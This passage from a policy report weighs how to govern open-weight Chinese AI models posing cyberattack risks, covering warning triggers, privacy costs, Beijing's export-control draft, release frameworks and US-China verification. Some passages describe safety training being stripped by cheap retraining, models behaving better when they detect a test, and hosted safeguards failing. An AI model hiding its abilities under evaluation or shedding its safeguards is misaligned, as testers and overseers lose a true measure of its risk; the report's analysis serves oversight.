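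| Two firms in one industry report the same intruder within a week | The industry's regulator or CISA | The regulator sends the technical details to the other firms that day |

The 10% trigger level is a judgement. It falls between K3, which completed 8% of the ExploitGym tasks, and GLM-5.3, which completed 15%. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's score itself, so agencies using this trigger would not have had to wait for CAISI's assessment in September.

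For the range, a threshold of three successes in ten runs balances false alarms against misses. A model that succeeds in 10% of runs, K3's observed rate, would reach the threshold in only about 7% of tests. One that succeeds in half its runs would reach it in about 95% of tests. If a single success were enough, the weaker model would set off the alarm in about 65% of tests (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65).

These triggers measure what a model can do rather than how far it trails American models. CNAS argues for judging Chinese systems this way. That is the right approach for warning defenders, since a water company faces the same attack whether the best closed model is four months ahead or ten. Policymakers deciding whether to restrict a model still have to consider what substitutes attackers already have.

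Agencies would have to raise the levels or change the tests as models improve, because nearly every new release might cross the old levels within a year, and staff who receive the same urgent warning every month soon ignore it. A trigger can only speed up patching and investigation, because the model stays in circulation.

### Privacy costs

Many organisations choose open models so that nobody else can read their data. A hospital that runs K3 on rented chips may have promised its patients that no outside company will see their records. If the law made hosts read every request, the hospital would lose that protection, and so would lawyers and journalists with confidential sources. Determined attackers would move to their own machines or to a host abroad, so the rule would greatly reduce honest users' privacy and mainly catch careless criminals.

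Attackers could also avoid a register of everyone who downloads a capable model by getting the file from someone who already had it. The register would contain the names of thousands of researchers, making it a tempting target for thieves.

Checking the identity of people who rent many chips is less intrusive. So is keeping payment and network records for a fixed period and releasing them to police only with a court's approval. Ninety days would probably have been long enough in South Korea, where the breaches came to light on 30 September and CrowdStrike examined the attacker's files within weeks. If a spy stayed hidden for a year, the records would be gone by the time anyone investigated, but keeping everyone's records for a year would expose far more people if someone stole them.

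Incident reports pose the least risk to privacy because they begin with a crime that has already happened. They can still expose a victim's customers, since the victim's logs may contain names, messages and passwords. Companies can share the intruder's addresses and tools and leave out the rest.

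## Agreements with Chinese developers and authorities on testing and release

Only a developer and its government can prevent a model's first release. Hosting companies, victims and foreign agencies can act only after the weights are public. To influence a Chinese model before release, other governments have to reach an agreement with a company such as Moonshot or Zhipu, or with Beijing.

Beijing could enforce such an agreement. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not see DeepSeek's V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 as an unacceptable risk.

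### What Beijing gains and risks from open models

Open weights help make up for China's shortage of computing power. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. A company that publishes its weights doesn't need enough chips to serve every user, because users and hosting companies supply their own. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their products to a published model, which matters because it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

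Open models also attract users who would not trust a Chinese company's own service. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said the company had to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API" (the connection customers use to reach a hosted model). Openness also helps China diplomatically, since access to models is the main thing it can offer the 29 countries that became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July.

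People can use capable open models to attack Chinese systems. In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that AI's growing ability to find flaws and plan attacks posed serious risks to the country's critical infrastructure (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The two models he named, Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, were American and closed. The open model GLM-5.3 would have been much easier to get for a criminal who wanted to attack a Chinese hospital that month.

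China's reputation is also at stake. Webster thinks a cyber catastrophe blamed on a Chinese model could lead to recriminations like those over Covid.

A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang in July that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China with them and the United States already has stronger models. That argument weakened in August, when Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash. This model needs far less hardware and built a working chain of Chrome exploits for about $20.

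### The tiered approach and doubts about a crackdown

Cheung and Wang think Beijing is converging on a tiered approach in which developers could publish basic models freely, the government would review advanced ones, and the most sensitive would stay in China. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a version of this in May at a roundtable held by a court of the Supreme People's Court. Under Chen's proposal, developers would only have to file paperwork for basic models, while advanced ones would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would in principle not publish core technology related to national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

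Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, that criterion would bar the publication of almost every good coding model.

In August these were still scholars' proposals, and Webster doubted that a crackdown was close. Some observers expect the Communist Party to act once dissidents can use open models against it. Webster thinks this is unlikely to trigger a crackdown, because Chinese internet platforms check users' identities and officials could probably trace anyone who tried to reach a large audience.

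Cyberattacks are a more plausible trigger. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, who thinks Beijing may find models of Mythos's ability too dangerous to release, especially openly. Webster replies that China was already very vulnerable to foreign spies and saboteurs, so a better model only changes the form of the problem. An attacker also needs skill, computing power and a motive, so an open release makes a decisive difference only to someone who has all three and lacks a good enough model. The South Korean breaches, which came to light six weeks after Webster wrote, suggest that some people can do a lot of damage with open models, though the victims were not Chinese.

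If a model helped someone develop a pathogen, Beijing might require developers to filter their training data instead of banning releases. Chinese experts have also told Webster that American companies, which are about six months ahead, will probably encounter any new danger first. Beijing could then stop the next Chinese release in time.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the best public closed model in general ability when Moonshot published it, which leaves officials little time to learn from American mistakes. American companies also monitor their closed models and block some misuse, so a few months without incident with Mythos 5 are little evidence of what would happen if anyone could download a similar model.

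Webster asked in mid-August whether officials would accept an open model as capable as Mythos. Within two weeks, Beijing had let Zhipu publish GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

### What Beijing has decided since

In July, Chinese officials met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on overseas access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The talks were partly about protecting Chinese technology, since they also covered tougher penalties for stealing it.

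On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports (Xinhua, *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见*, 2026). This time the commerce ministry gave misuse as a reason, with its spokesperson saying in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that "non-state actors" or malicious organisations could use some of these technologies to harm China and the rest of the world. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI technology for finding software flaws.

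The draft would also restrict large models. According to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, a model would qualify if its training took more than 10^26 operations, if it had more than 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights), or if it ranked among the world's ten most capable. But the restriction would hardly affect publication:

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
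|---|---|
| Sells access through a hosted service | No export control |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Export licence |

The controls would not cover models that are already public, such as K3 and GLM-5.3. For other models, a company that installs one privately for a single German manufacturer could face a stricter check than a company that releases the same model to everyone, including criminals. This is an odd way to prevent misuse, but it makes more sense if the main aim is to keep valuable technology from foreign competitors without losing the benefits of open models.

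The size threshold would also miss some dangerous models. K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would have exceeded it, but GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, is less than a sixth of the limit. The separate restriction on technology for finding flaws might cover Flash, but companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

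One part of the policy took effect immediately: companies must register before exporting anything on the draft list until the ministries finish revising it. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gained the right to publish models openly and license them abroad. Stan had not verified this.

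The registration form mainly covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its purpose and its expected value. These fields suit the sale of a machine to a known buyer better than the release of a file that anyone can download, and none of them covers the model's results in safety tests. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the new system has not stopped open releases of leading models.

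The draft could still be useful because it would require a government licence, even if an automatic one, before publication. Beijing could later make the licence for some models depend on a test, without creating a new system. China also requires public AI services to pass a security review before launch, though Just Security describes the review as a check on content. A new version of the government's AI safety framework, published in September, is only guidance.

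### What an agreement could require

An agreement would have to start with better testing. Tse and colleagues recommend that testers retrain the model for harm, as an attacker would, and then measure what it can do. They cite research in which a safety-trained model, when asked, wrote the harmful examples that researchers needed to undo its safety training. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 showed that such retraining is cheap, so cost is no reason to skip this test.

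In 2025, OpenAI similarly delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests. It deliberately trained the model to carry out malicious tasks and found that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that other people then published hundreds of versions without safeguards, and that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

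The test was meant to find out what stripped versions could do, so their existence doesn't mean it failed. Its weakness was that its standard compared each model only with those already available, which lets small increases in risk add up.

The second requirement would be early notice to defenders. The main precedent is GLM-5.3, which Zhipu gave to its security partners two weeks early. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which wrote the November framework with Zhipu, said this was, as far as he knew, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Zhipu also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects.

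Two weeks was too short, because maintainers take about that long on average to patch one serious flaw, and the ledger listed nine per project. If maintainers first heard of these flaws when Zhipu announced the model, most users would have had no patch to install when the weights came out.

Zhipu also let the public try GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter under the name Ox Alpha before confirming what it was. An agreement should cover smaller versions and anonymous trials. Otherwise, a developer could test its largest model carefully while people were already using a smaller one.

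A third requirement could be a period of hosted access before the developer releases the weights. Moonshot's eleven days of hosted access to K3 left little time to act on test results. UK AISI and CAISI published theirs four days before the release, and without the weights they could not freely retrain the model. For the tests to affect the release, Moonshot would have had to give the testers a protected copy of the weights and wait for their results before setting a release date.

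A longer hosted period could help defenders a good deal. In the earlier example, a closed model finds a flaw 120 days before an open model can exploit it. If every organisation eventually patches, 29% are still exposed on day 120, and another 60 days would reduce this to 11%. If only 26% ever finish patching, the exposed share would fall only from 82% to 77%. Both estimates assume that the hosted service keeps attackers from using the model during that period, which K3's safeguards did not do in the British and American tests.

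The hardest term to agree on would be the level of ability above which a developer withholds a model's weights. A limit of 10% on ExploitGym, the level suggested earlier for warning defenders, would have let Moonshot publish K3 but stopped Zhipu from publishing GLM-5.3. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, the same limit would block the release of models that give attackers almost nothing new.

The governments could instead tie the limit to the best open model available, but then each release would raise the limit for the next one. If developers could publish models that scored up to twice as high as the best open model, two releases could raise the best score from GLM-5.3's 15% to 60%. A fixed limit that the governments review every six months would be safer, because they could check whether defenders had kept up before raising it.

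### Two frameworks for deciding on a release

Developers and researchers have already proposed general rules. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, made a tiered European proposal in July 2025. Concordia AI and Zhipu published their own rules in November 2026.

| Question | Concordia AI and Zhipu | European proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the risk? | Mainly the developer | The developer, using standards from government safety institutes |
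| When are full weights acceptable? | When the risk is broadly acceptable even for altered copies | When there is credible evidence that developers can control the risks |
| What happens in between? | Staged release, hosted access or downloads for approved users | Downloads for checked researchers, or a controlled environment without the weights |
| What happens above the limit? | The developer suspends or postpones the release | Some models might never be safe to publish |

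Both proposals are voluntary, and neither sets a test score that would decide a particular case. The European paper compares limiting model downloads to vetted researchers with the UK Biobank's practice of giving medical data only to approved scientists. Such a limit would keep many of the research benefits, but one careless or dishonest recipient could leak the model.

Tse and colleagues discuss the special problems of open weights in more detail. They argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, and they want developers to assess the model that a skilled attacker could make from the weights.

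If this rule had applied in August, Zhipu would have had to judge GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. The framework presents that release as a good example of staged access, but access was staged for only two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, still require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploits.

The framework could also lead to decisions that are too lenient because it bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models well below them need only light checks. GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits, but it was a big improvement on anything criminals could already download. A comparison with the best open model would be more relevant to misuse.

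The acceptable risk also depends on how well the society receiving the model can cope with attacks. Public weights are available in every country at once, so a developer would have to consider how a poorly defended town would cope, not only a well-defended bank.

Özcan and colleagues rely more on outside institutions. They want government safety institutes to set thresholds and test methods, and point to Britain's work on "safety cases", structured arguments with evidence that a system meets a standard. This would suit an international agreement better because, as Tse and colleagues accept, developers with different attitudes to risk will reach different conclusions about the same model. But the institutes have different priorities too, and agreeing on a common standard could take years.

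### Market access in return for testing

To put pressure on developers, Just Security proposes requiring American and Chinese models to pass the same tests for cyberattack, biological weapons and escape from human control before anyone can offer them on the American market. Regulators could withdraw a model if later tests found a problem. China already makes foreign developers pass its own review before they serve the Chinese public, so it would have trouble objecting to the principle.

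The United States would first have to require such tests of its own companies, and the bills that might do so are not law. The tests would also have to happen before a model's weights were published. If a model failed a test after that, keeping it off the American market would amount to banning weights that attackers already had.

Chinese developers might not give up much for access. Airbnb and DoorDash paid them nothing for their models, so losing such users would not reduce their income. Moonshot and Alibaba have more to lose, since Webster reports that they now want a share of the revenue that outside hosting companies earn from their models. Zhipu would also lose some of the attention that openness was meant to bring it. A developer that mainly wanted users in Asia or Africa could ignore the American tests.

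Market access is therefore more likely to win small concessions than large ones. Moonshot might accept a few weeks of testing if American companies could host its model on the day of release. But it is very unlikely to keep its best model closed permanently in return for customers who mostly pay it nothing.

The choice of tester would also matter. Moonshot would be reluctant to give unpublished weights to the US Commerce Department, which controls exports of the chips Moonshot needs. Under the Chinese draft, handing over the weights might also count as an export. Just Security suggests a neutral international agency whose results every government would accept, but setting one up would take a long time. In the meantime, a Chinese laboratory could run tests that both sides had agreed on while foreign observers watched, so the weights would not have to leave China.

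### What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed

The United States and China have started talks about AI risk, but have not started on rules for open models. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to China's written account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written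 statement released after the talks included this agreement.

None of these statements commits either country to test an open model or delay the release of its weights. "Human control" is also a separate issue from misuse, because a model like GLM-5.3 is still under human control when a criminal uses it to attack a bank. The Chinese commerce ministry came closer to addressing misuse in October, when it called for dialogue with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading and of losing control of it (ifeng).

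The incident channel could be useful before the governments agree on anything more ambitious. In a case like the South Korean breaches, American officials could ask Beijing to have DeepSeek check whether the attacker had used its hosted service. The governments could also use the channel to warn each other before a developer publishes a model that writes exploits unusually well. A few weeks' notice would give CISA and its Chinese counterpart time to tell hospitals and power companies which systems to patch first.

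### Verification, distrust and defection

A promise not to publish weights is easier to check than most promises about weapons, because the developer would break it in public. But other governments would discover the breach only when it was too late to recall the model. So the threat of losing something, such as market access, would have to deter the developer beforehand.

A developer could also cheat by giving testers a weaker version than the one it plans to publish. Testers could detect this by comparing the hash of the file they examined with the hash of the published one. Tse and colleagues warn that a model may also behave better when it detects a test. Retraining the model to do harmful tasks should make its abilities harder to hide, though testers can't be sure they have found its full ability.

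Sharing the tests is also a problem because a good set of exploit tasks contains information that could help an attacker, and a developer that has seen the tasks can prepare its model for them. The governments could publish the kinds of task and the passing score but have a third party hold the tasks.

Distrust may be a bigger obstacle than these technical problems. American officials accuse Chinese laboratories of stealing from American models. Chen, the security minister, criticises foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems" (Martin). If American officials ask China to withhold its best open models, Chinese officials may suspect that the real aim is to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper competitors. The request would be more credible if the same limits applied to Amazon, Nvidia and every other American developer of open models.

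China and the United States would both gain from sharing information about software flaws. Zhipu's ledger includes parts of Linux, which runs on servers in both countries. If Zhipu and Anthropic reported flaws in such software to the same maintainers through one agreed process, users in both countries would get the patches, and neither company would have to reveal its weights.

A single developer could undermine even a well-designed agreement. In an early example that Özcan and colleagues describe, Anthropic judged in 2025 that its closed Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, and put extra safeguards on it. DeepSeek meanwhile published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, which don't measure weapons risk. The updated R1 was therefore not necessarily as dangerous, but no common rule required DeepSeek to check.

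This problem gets harder as the number of developers grows. If ten companies could each build a model above the limit, and each had an independent 95% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all ten would do so is about 60% (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). The first to break its promise would also get most of the attention and users. Voluntary promises are therefore weaker than a licence condition that Beijing applies to every Chinese laboratory, with a matching rule for American ones. France's Mistral and others would have to join as their models caught up.

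Companies are more likely to keep a promise to delay than a promise never to publish. Zhipu still won users despite its two-week delay, and a company that waits two months for test results can still expect to release its model. A permanent ban on publication would give it a strong reason to break the agreement as soon as a competitor came close. The first agreement should therefore require tests, notice to defenders and a fixed delay, and reserve permanent withholding for models that would give attackers far more help than any open model does.
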